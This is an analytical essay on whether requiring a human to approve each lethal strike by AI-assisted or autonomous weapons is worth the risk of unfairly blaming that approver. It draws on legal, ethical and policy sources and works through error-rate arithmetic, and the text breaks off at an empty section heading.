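# Is mandatory human approval of lethal force worth the risk of scapegoating the approver?

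## What an approval rule requires and what scapegoating means

An approval rule is a law, order or policy that forbids a strike unless a particular person, the approver, has consented to it. The idea has gained support as armed forces have relied more on software to find targets. A decision support system recommends targets or actions, and a person formally decides. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, as reported by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, is a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Supporters of approval rules expect the approver to prevent wrongful killing and to answer for the strikes that go ahead. Critics reply that approvers often cannot prevent much, and then take the blame for failures that began with designers, intelligence staff or commanders.

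Suppose an armed drone is circling above a road at night. Its software identifies a pickup truck as an enemy vehicle, and a prompt to approve a strike appears on an operator's screen. She has about a minute to respond. If she approves, the drone launches a missile. If she refuses or does nothing, it does not fire.

### Approving, supervising, activating

The operator could have a different job with the same drone and truck. If she supervises, the drone will fire when the minute is up unless she presses a stop button. She sees the same picture and has the same time, but if she is distracted or undecided, the drone now fires, whereas before it would not have. Alternatively, nobody might watch the screen at all. A commander switches the weapon on at dusk, having set the area, the hours and the kind of vehicle it may attack, and four hours later it finds the truck. The commander made a decision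 about a type of target in an area, but nobody decided whether to attack this particular truck.

An operator is an approver only if the drone cannot fire without his consent. This distinction is less clear in practice. An officer who signs a list of forty targets has approved each of them on paper, though he may have properly examined only three. Official terms don't help much either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons.

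A signature is also weak evidence of who decided. Real control means having the information, time, skill and authority to refuse a strike and have the refusal obeyed. The operator above could lack any one of these. She may see a grainy box and none of the intelligence behind it. She may have one minute for a judgment that needs ten, or lack the training to tell a farm truck from a military one in infrared. Or she may know the truck is a farmer's and refuse, only for a superior to overrule her. Consent without real control is nominal approval, and an approval rule can easily produce it, because the rule requires consent but does not by itself supply any of the four conditions.

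Even with all four conditions met, an operator could approve a target without enough checking because the software has been right all week. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking is called automation bias. An approver who could have checked but didn't bother to deserves some blame, though less if her commanders set a pace that made checking look like obstruction.

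Advocates claim four benefits for approval. The approver can stop errors, for example by noticing that a targeted truck is carrying a family. She can slow escalation, because a person who hesitates gives leaders time to reconsider before one strike provokes another. Her decision respects the dignity of the people targeted, on the view that a human being should weigh a life before anyone takes it. Approval also keeps someone answerable, since an investigator can ask her why she said yes, but this puts her at risk of being scapegoated.

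### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied how people assign blame after accidents in highly automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation instead, by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure. Her two main cases were a nuclear power station and an airliner, neither of which involved a weapon.

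On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to fix a clogged pipe at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater. The reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Valves that workers had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were shut. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking that too much water was flowing, they turned off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

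Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the story left out the managers and designers. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The designers had built a control room that hid the state of the plant from the operators.

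Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Soon the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. French investigators described a combination of causes, while American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

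Elish's most useful observation for approval rules is that, under the US certification standards in this second case, an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. A weapon could have the same feature. If its specification requires only that it propose a target and wait for consent, it has met that specification even when the operator accepts a bad target, and the error is by definition the operator's.

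She found blame starting to fall on a supervisor in the same way. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features did not operate while Uber's software was driving. So a person who supervises a machine and can stop it can be blamed for its failures, just as a person who approves its actions can.

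Human operators do not always take the blame for a machine's failure. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry had assigned fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have known anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. She expects operators to become "crumple zones" for a system's failures mainly in the first days after a heavily publicised accident.

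She describes a mechanism and chose cases to illustrate it. She does not estimate how often it operates, and she wrote about public perceptions of blame, chiefly in the United States, rather than legal liability. The pilots and plant operators in her cases were also trying to control a failing machine, whereas an approver answers a yes-or-no question that somebody else has framed. That could make the approver's position better, because refusing is simple, or worse, because a recorded "yes" is easy to point to afterwards. Only military cases can settle whether armed forces treat approvers the way she describes.

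An approver is scapegoated when people blame her for more than her knowledge and control warrant and fail to examine others who contributed. Reprimanding an operator who ignored a clear view of children in the truck is not scapegoating. It becomes scapegoating if the inquiry ends with her even though the software had mislabelled every truck that week and her commander knew. This can happen without anyone planning it. Elish writes that a crumple zone is "more than just the articulation of a scapegoat", because the way the system divides up the work pushes blame towards the nearest human. Having an approver may even hide a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because the public can unfairly blame her.

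### What the rules now require

There is no treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons, so no such treaty requires states to use approvers. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what armed forces may attack, applies whatever the weapon. States have discussed more specific rules for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The Turkish outlet A News reported that the states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The instrument may or may not become a binding protocol.

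Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night of the talks. He favours a treaty, which may affect his account. Early in the week a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft was only a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions, and an hour and a half later the wording had been weakened to "elaborate". Since the CCW works by consensus, any one state can block the next step too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nonetheless called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding prohibitions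 and limits, regretted a missed opportunity. Even the stronger draft would not by itself have required human approval of any strike, since that would have depended on which restrictions the states went on to write.

The United States has a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but it is not an approval rule. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 directive. Its key provision, in the department's own summary, is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This design requirement leaves open whether anyone must consent before each strike. Because the wording covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment of the commander who switched the drone on at dusk might be enough.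 All three versions of the drone could comply if they also met the directive's other demands, including evidence of reliable performance under realistic conditions and appropriate care by the people who authorise or operate the weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying over the phrase "appropriate" judgment from 2012 without making it any clearer, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, noted the same omission. A flexible standard has some merit, since there is less time to deliberate when a gun is shooting down missiles approaching a warship than when a drone is flying above a town. But under a standard that flexible, the drone's operator cannot tell whether the strike needs her consent.

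The text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, with yearly reviews after that. No published revision has come to light, but there may be an unannounced one, since the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained that doctrine, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine contrasts current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the truck example, that would be a move from approving to supervising. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop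 "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That assurance covers present practice, which officials can change more easily than a law.

Congress may not settle the matter either. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill's drafters did not specify what that judgment would look like, and the bill had yet to reach the Senate floor. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) records a committee's approval in July, which does not make the bill law. If US operators must approve every strike today, that obligation comes from something other than the public text of Directive 3000.09, such as a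 campaign's rules of engagement.

### Compared with what?

Since the present rules leave states free to choose, the value of an approval rule depends on what they would do without one. For the drone, the realistic alternative might be a supervisor with a stop button, or a commander who limits the weapon to a stretch of road for a few hours. Sometimes it is no strike at all. Comparing an approver with an unrestrained machine would overstate the value of approval.

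Suppose the software proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 would be wrongful, and approvers stop 20 of those 50. Their catch rate, the share of wrongful proposed strikes that they stop, is 40 per cent. If supervisors would have stopped 15 of the same 50 without the approval rule, then the rule has prevented five wrongful strikes, and a military that credits it with 20 overstates its benefit. A full account would also count the lawful strikes that approvers wrongly refuse. Slower escalation, dignity and answerability can't be counted this way, but the same comparison applies, because a commander who activates a weapon also makes a human decision and can also face questions about it.

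The other 30 wrongful strikes went ahead with an approver's consent on record. Some of those approvers will have been careless. Others will have had a grainy picture, one minute to decide and no good reason to doubt the software, and they are the ones at risk of scapegoating. Supervisors and commanders run some of that risk too, as the Uber driver found, so an approval rule should be judged by what approval achieves compared with the realistic alternative, and by how much unfair blame it puts on approvers beyond what people would have faced anyway.

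## Three positions on requiring a human approver

Hardly anyone defends nominal approval. Humanitarian lawyers want a person to decide properly, with real control. Sceptics of human oversight doubt that the approver will get that control, and suspect that institutions want her there mainly to absorb the blame. Supporters of autonomous weapons think a good enough machine could operate without an approver. All three groups can agree that a drone operator with a grainy picture and one minute to decide is a poor safeguard. But the lawyers might recommend giving her a better picture, the sceptics grounding the drone, and the supporters of autonomous weapons letting it fire on its own.

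### Keeping a human decision

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (IHL) and works to protect victims of war, has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021, but it does not ask for a person to approve every strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, its position paper of December 2025, sets out its most detailed legal case, with demands that depend on what the weapon attacks.

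The case for requiring a human approver begins with who must apply the law. Before an attack, somebody must judge whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and which precautions would reduce that harm. The ICRC holds that these judgements belong to the humans who plan, decide on or carry out the attack. Software can do technical work, such as matching a shape to a type of vehicle, but a person must still determine that the target is lawful and that the software is good enough for this attack, and remains accountable for both conclusions.

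A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon can make these judgements too, but she has to make them early. The ICRC treats each strike by the weapon as an attack that began when she activated it, so she must satisfy herself beforehand that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it shuts down, will be lawful. She can do that for a gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea, but hardly for a drone that hunts pickup trucks. The ICRC gives a similar example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which could easily strike the similar trucks of fleeing civilians.

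People are even harder to judge in advance, because their legal status can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he means to sell them, but is a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC adds that armed forces which sent out swarms of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury might be fighting on the basis that nobody will survive, which IHL forbids.

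The ICRC wants a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human intervenes between activation and strike, so the ban would in effect require a person to choose, or at least approve, each human target.

The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects their users cannot understand, predict and explain, which would probably cover some that rely on machine learning. It would allow other autonomous weapons, but only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. States would have to limit how long each weapon operates, over what area and how many times it may strike, and keep it away from civilians. Where feasible, a human should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, the weapon needs a way to destroy or disable itself. None of these rules requires a human to approve a particular strike. Laurent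 Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, stressed to reporters in August 2026 that the organisation was not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons*.

Under these rules, a human would have to decide whether to strike the pickup truck from the last section, because a pickup is not military by nature. Neither the commander who activates the drone at dusk nor the supervisor with a stop button could lawfully leave the choice of target to the drone. The operator who must press "approve" could still use it, since her approval takes it outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon could destroy a tank, which is military by nature, and kill the crew without anyone approving the strike, if it met the other restrictions.

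States have not accepted the ban. In July 2026, government experts produced a draft text that omitted it and dropped an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a good enough basis for negotiations but asked for both provisions. Its proposed wording, which closely follows the description of banned anti-personnel landmines, would forbid weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Its reasons also extend beyond the battlefield, because police might use such weapons, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort, and armed groups might acquire them.

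When the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the ICRC repeated its call for the ban and, A News reported, pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Those states' support for negotiating an instrument did not amount to agreement on what it should prohibit. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, again appealed to states to revisit a specific ban.

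The legal argument would weaken if engineers built a machine that could reliably recognise surrender. The ICRC also makes an ethical argument that would still hold. Its report *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a two-day meeting with outside experts, looked for objections that would apply even to a dependable weapon, and settled on objections based on human agency, moral responsibility and dignity.

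Agency here means that a person's intention connects directly to a particular attack. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon specifies a general type of target, such as a type of armoured vehicle, an area and a number of hours, whereas someone who picks a target intends to hit a particular vehicle at a particular place and time. The ICRC thought it was not enough that "humans have developed, deployed and activated the weapon system". It made a similar point about moral responsibility. After an autonomous strike, an investigator could explain that the dead soldiers matched the weapon's target description, but perhaps nobody could give a reason for killing them in those circumstances. A person might have spared them even though the law allowed the attack. The concern about dignity is that it matters how people come to be killed, as well as whether they are killed.

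The ICRC wrote that assigning legal responsibility to a commander or operator is not sufficient, because someone must also be able to justify the killing. An approval rule that only identified who was responsible would not meet that standard. The ICRC also warned of a "moral buffer", where an operator treats the computer as a legitimate authority and shifts responsibility onto it. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", blame shifts from the machine to the human. Both could happen after the same strike if the operator felt that the software had made the decision and the public concluded that the operator had made it.

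In 2018 the ICRC said these concerns would "perhaps" rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. By 2025 it said a treaty must prohibit them. In 2018 it could cite some public support, including a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries in which 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent favoured them. Opposition ranged from 31 per cent in India to 69 per cent in Russia, and the ICRC cautioned that public opinion is not the same as public conscience.

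Much of the academic work on this side concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Scholars have tried to make the phrase more precise by asking what the human is there to do, and have proposed three roles.

As a *fail-safe actor*, the approver prevents a faulty weapon from hitting civilians. Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person overall, she may catch many of the ones it does make. Researchers have got image-recognition systems to mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, errors few people would make.

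An approver who serves as an *accountability attractor* has enough knowledge and control for a court to convict her fairly if the strike is a crime. Without such a person, a commander can say that the weapon surprised him, and a programmer can say that nobody could have tested it on every battlefield. Although the term suggests a scapegoat, she is supposed to deserve the blame because she controls the strike.

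As a *moral agency enactor* she makes sure that a decision about someone's life comes from a being capable of moral choice.

The scholars who proposed these roles do not think that approval alone is normally enough to fill them. By default, they would have a person pick the target or choose among several that the software suggests. They would let software pick a single target and wait for consent only in exceptional cases that states had agreed on, such as when planners had already chosen the target and the approver just confirms that nothing has changed, or when the area has no civilians, like the high seas or a desert. They would accept a supervisor with a stop button only for purely defensive weapons aimed at objects, such as missile interceptors. The operator answering a yes-or-no prompt about a pickup truck on a public road does not meet their default.

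A soldier's account of his own mistake gives this position much of its human appeal. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking his men and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

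He still wants humans to decide in close ground combat. He accepts that software might have helped him by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing. But in a wartime street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks telling these apart takes judgement about intent and context that more data and computing power will not supply.

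Ramos's case supports the argument that requiring human approval makes someone answerable. He knew what he had decided, said so at once, and could explain why. But his case is evidence against the claim that human approval prevents errors. He had trained observers, air support and the authority to refuse, and he approved the strike because everything he knew favoured it. Exhaustion may have contributed, but even a rested officer might have had no reason to refuse. His information also came from people he had trained with. An approver who gets her information from a program cannot question it as Ramos could have questioned a sniper.

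Everyone who wants to keep a human decision has to assume that armed forces can and will give the person deciding real control. Without that control, she cannot judge whether a killing is lawful, justify it or catch the machine's mistakes. The ICRC did not defend this assumption for the decision support systems that many approvers now use, because it excluded them from its 2025 paper. The ICRC had already observed in its ethics report that over-reliance on a program's output would make the human decision that follows less meaningful. A state could comply with a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons by having a program name each human target and an exhausted lieutenant click "yes" several hundred times a day.

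### Approval as a shield for institutions

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks scapegoating is likely enough to count against the whole approach of requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software. He studied public administration, not war. For example, a judge might consult a program's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. He found that the policies' drafters had assumed, without examining the assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The research he reviewed suggested that they mostly can't, partly because they are poor at telling when to overrule a program's output.

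Green argues that a human check also does harm. An agency that could not defend a faulty program on its merits can adopt it by promising that a person will review each decision. The promise reassures the public but does not fix the program. When the program injures someone, the agency and the company that sold it can both blame the reviewer.

The same could happen with weapons. Suppose a program for identifying enemy fighters gets ten of every hundred identifications wrong. No sensible commander would let it fire by itself, but he might use it if a human had to approve each strike. If the approver catches three of the ten errors, seven wrongful strikes go ahead that would not have happened if he had not used the program. The approval rule has then made things worse, even though the approver appears to have saved three lives.

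Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Before fielding a system, a military version might require commanders to measure how often real approvers catch errors in realistic exercises. Public review would be harder because armed forces keep targeting details secret, but a legislative committee with access to classified material might do some of the reviewing.

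Three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), make a related criticism in *Humans in the Loop*, which includes lethal drones among its examples. They describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering formula for dividing work between what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers who worry that a machine lacks some human ability add a human and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. But people and machines working together also create problems that neither has alone. For example, a pilot who relies on an autopilot for years may lose the skill he needs when it fails.

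They also point out that lawmakers rarely say what the human is for. Crootof and her co-authors list many possible purposes, including correcting errors, coping with emergencies, giving reasons, protecting dignity, slowing things down and taking liability. These need different arrangements. To correct errors, an operator needs good information and enough time to study it, whereas she can slow things down just by being slow. Taking liability requires only a name and a signature, so it's the cheapest purpose for a military to provide for. If a rule doesn't specify the purpose, a defence ministry can claim that the approver is there to correct errors but equip her only to take liability.

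Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement, including the interface, the training, the workload and the machine, and to decide deliberately what the person should do. They do not conclude that humans should be taken out of the loop. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who writes about military technology, is more pessimistic. Her paper *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021) questions whether people can have morally adequate control over weapons that depend on AI. She argues that the system influences what its operators see, how fast they must act and which options look reasonable, so by the time they decide, the technology has already shaped the judgement that was supposed to govern it. If she is right, giving operators more time or a clearer picture would help less than the Red Cross or the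 law professors hope.

These writers disagree about whether approval could be repaired, and they draw on civilian evidence, legal analysis and philosophy rather than a count of what happened to military approvers. The charge that approvers shield institutions holds only if the institutions would have faced more scrutiny without them, which will not always be the case. For example, if an autonomous weapon kills a farmer at night in a war zone, there may be no investigation of anybody. An approver would then shield the institution from little, and her signature might be an investigator's only starting point.

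Someone who doubts the value of human approvers can still oppose autonomous weapons. Green would let an agency use an algorithm only after justifying its use, and an agency that failed to do so would have to go without the algorithm. An army that cited his findings and simply removed the approver would be ignoring this requirement.

### Doing without an approver

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, argues that opponents of autonomous weapons idealize human soldiers. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, examines the moral claim that only a human may decide to kill and the practical claim that machines will never follow IHL as well as people. He argues that both assume a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons soundly, controls fear and anger, and reliably does what he intends. Decades of psychological research suggest that this soldier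 does not exist. Real soldiers misjudge probabilities, see what they expect to see, conform to their group and grow vengeful when friends die. Critics are therefore comparing machines' actual defects with imaginary human virtues, which biases the comparison against machines.

Ramos's night in Khowst fits Heller's description well enough. He was tired, under threat and surrounded by people he trusted, who all agreed with one another. Heller also rightly expects lawyers and philosophers to show how their proposals perform in practice, as they usually expect engineers to do.

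Human frailty is a better argument against leaving targeting to soldiers than against adding an approver to a machine. An approver can only refuse strikes that the software has already proposed, so her fear or prejudice cannot by itself add a wrongful strike. If the drone would have hit ten farmers' trucks without her, it hits ten or fewer with her. She can still do damage by refusing lawful strikes, by taking too long, or by giving her commanders the false confidence that worries Green. Someone arguing for her removal needs to establish those harms, and citing human frailty in general is not enough.

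Others go beyond Heller's criticism and claim that autonomous weapons could be morally preferable. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued early in the debate that a machine could follow the laws of war more faithfully than soldiers. It feels no anger or panic, and because it does not need to protect itself, its programmers can make it hold fire when in doubt. Arkin acknowledged that engineers first had to solve very difficult problems, above all distinguishing targets from everyone else, and he did not assume they would succeed.

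Riesen (2022) argues in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that autonomous weapons would protect drone operators from psychological and moral harm. Remote-controlled drones already keep their operators out of physical danger, but the operators still kill people and have to live with it. He limits his case to weapons that can reliably obey the laws of war and are used by the side fighting a just war. He also thinks armies could eventually use non-lethal force more often, since a machine can take risks that no one would ask of a soldier. On this view, an approval rule exposes the approver to harm that technology could spare her, and the threat of scapegoating adds to that harm.

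In 2018, the ICRC addressed the claim that autonomous weapons would spare more civilians, calling it contentious in the absence of supporting evidence. It argued that precision depends on how people use a weapon as well as on how it works, and that an accurate missile offers no protection if the information about the target is wrong. AI has improved greatly since then, but there is still little combat evidence on the most relevant use, fully autonomous attacks on people. The Citizen reported in August 2026 that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people.

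The most urgent version of the case comes from Ukraine, where officials and drone makers argue from necessity more than from moral theory. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and loses them at a rate it cannot sustain indefinitely. A pilot normally flies one attack drone at a time, so Ukraine has a strong interest in letting one person send out many. Russian jamming also cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last stretch before the target. A drone that has to wait for approval after losing the link will crash or turn back.

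In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar (2025) estimated that letting drones navigate the final approach by themselves raised the share that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the higher rate, fewer soldiers have to fly, carry and launch drones within range of the enemy to achieve the same result.

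How far jamming weakens the case for mandatory approval depends on when the approver consents. Typically, a pilot finds the vehicle, marks it and lets the drone steer itself over the last few hundred metres, so a person has chosen the target before the jamming begins. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes such a drone because someone has already selected its target. Once the link is lost, however, the pilot cannot call off the strike if a bus pulls up alongside. Jamming defeats an approval rule only when the drone must find its own target after losing the link. Even then, an army may have alternatives. Both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

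The argument from losses is also weaker than it seems. The ICRC noted that remote control also keeps soldiers out of harm's way, so the duty to protect them does not favour autonomy in particular, except perhaps where nobody could react in time, as in missile defence. An approver can sit in a bunker far from the front. The manpower argument is harder to answer. If one person launches fifty drones and each finds a target within the same few minutes, she must either approve the strikes without checking them properly or leave most of the drones unused. An outnumbered army that insists on careful approval gives up strikes that might have saved its own soldiers.

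The case for removing the approver depends on the machine being reliable enough where its supporters mean to use it. Riesen makes this one of his conditions, and Arkin treated it as an open problem. A Ukrainian commander might accept a lower standard along an empty stretch of front, where almost anything that moves is military, than in a village where people still live. A machine may be reliable enough for that front but not for the village, so success in one place would not justify dropping approval in the other.

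### Where they part

Some of the disagreement is about facts. In the last section's imaginary campaign, approvers stopped 20 of the 50 wrongful strikes that the software proposed. Those who want to keep a human decision expect that approvers with more time and better information would stop more than 20. Green would expect the number to stay low whatever the rule said, and would ask whether the military would have adopted software that got 50 strikes wrong if it could not have promised an approver. Supporters of autonomy would try to reduce the 50 by improving the software. If it proposed only ten wrongful strikes, approvers who still caught 40 per cent would stop four, with the same delays and the same number of people exposed to blame. Tests of humans alone or machines alone will not resolve this, because the result depends on how the two perform together, which will vary with the terrain,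 the workload and the kind of target.

They also disagree about who would be held responsible if no human had to approve a strike. Green's argument suggests that institutions would have to answer for their own choices if they had no reviewer to blame. The concern behind the accountability attractor is that everyone would have an excuse and courts would convict no one.

Better evidence would not settle the moral questions. Suppose trials showed that the drone, acting alone, struck fewer civilians than soldiers who chose the targets. Arkin and Riesen would see a strong reason to use the drone. Someone who accepts the ICRC's ethical argument could accept that result and still object, because no person had weighed the lives of those it killed. She would then have to say how many additional deaths she would accept to have a human decide, and any number much above zero would be hard to defend to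 the victims' families.

The other moral question is what an armed force may ask of its approvers. Ramos treated responsibility as part of command and accepted it without being asked. He had authority over the men who fired and could have told them to wait. A junior operator whom a program prompts forty times in a shift has much less control over what she answers for. Riesen would like to relieve her of the task, and Crootof and her co-authors would redesign it. The ICRC would require her, or someone like her, to decide whenever the target is a person. That requirement is justified only if she has the means to refuse.

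## Whether approvers catch wrongful strikes

An approver can prevent errors only by refusing strikes. How much good this does depends on how many wrongful strikes she stops, how many lawful ones she stops by mistake, and whether commanders use a less accurate system because she is there. Armed forces keep most of the relevant records secret. The public evidence comes from experiments, a few investigated accidents, and insiders' accounts that the armed forces dispute.

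### The break-even point

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 100 would be wrongful. If approvers catch 50 per cent of the wrongful strikes, 50 still go ahead, and if they catch only 5 per cent, 95 do.

The share of wrongful strikes an approver stops means little unless we also know the share of lawful strikes she refuses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrongful. If she decided each case by tossing a coin, she would stop about 50 of the wrongful strikes, but also about 450 of the 900 lawful ones. Her judgement helps only if she refuses a larger share of wrongful strikes than of lawful ones.

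Requiring an approver may also lead the army to use a less accurate program. Green sees the same danger in civilian government. Suppose commanders would let a program fire without approval only if it made no more than 100 errors in 1,000 proposals, but would accept 150 if a person had to approve each strike. The approver would then have to stop 50 wrongful strikes just to offset the program's extra errors.

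| Catch rate | Wrongful strikes, program with 100 errors | Wrongful strikes, program with 150 errors |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 100 | 150 |
| 5% | 95 | 142.5 |
| One third | about 67 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |

If the approver catches one third of the errors, the worse program leads to as many wrongful strikes as the better program would alone. If she catches half, it leads to fewer, and if she catches 5 per cent, it leads to about 42 more.

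More generally, let e₀ be the error rate of the system the army would use without an approver, e₁ the error rate of the system it uses with one, and c her catch rate. Without her, a share e₀ of proposals become wrongful strikes. With her, the share is e₁(1 − c). The second is smaller only if

c > 1 − e₀/e₁.

If the army accepts twice the error rate from its software because an approver is present, she must catch more than half the errors to reduce wrongful strikes. If it holds the software to the same standard with or without her, every wrongful strike she stops is a gain. An army can therefore secure that gain by testing its software as though nobody would check its output.

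The threshold rises if the realistic alternative already includes some human control. If a supervisor with a stop button would have halted 15 of the better program's 100 wrongful strikes, the approver has to let fewer than 85 through to improve on that. With the worse program, she would need to stop more than 65 of 150, or 43 per cent. If the army would not have attacked at all without an approver, wrongful strikes rise unless she stops every one. Someone defending the approval rule would then have to argue that the lawful strikes were worth the wrongful ones.

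The formula also holds only if the number of proposals stays the same. Suppose commanders process 3,000 proposals instead of 1,000 because there is an approver, and 10 per cent are still wrong. The approver must now stop more than 200 of the 300 wrongful strikes to keep the total below the original 100. If she stops 200 or fewer, the army might still accept the result because it would also hit many more lawful targets, but it could not claim that approval had reduced the number of mistakes.

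Refusing lawful strikes also does harm, though people will disagree about how much. A platoon under fire would consider each refusal more harmful than a humanitarian lawyer would. Suppose the approver refuses a tenth of the worse program's 850 lawful strikes, and commanders consider ten such refusals as bad as one wrongful strike. Her 85 refusals then count as 8.5 wrongful strikes, which raises the break-even catch rate from 33 to 39 per cent.

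The public record doesn't show how often armies accept worse software because an approver is present, but they have an incentive to. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets to people. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that it preserves human judgement. If they are right, a program can face weaker requirements because a person must approve its recommendations. That doesn't prove that the program makes more errors, but it removes one reason to check.

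### What the experiments measured

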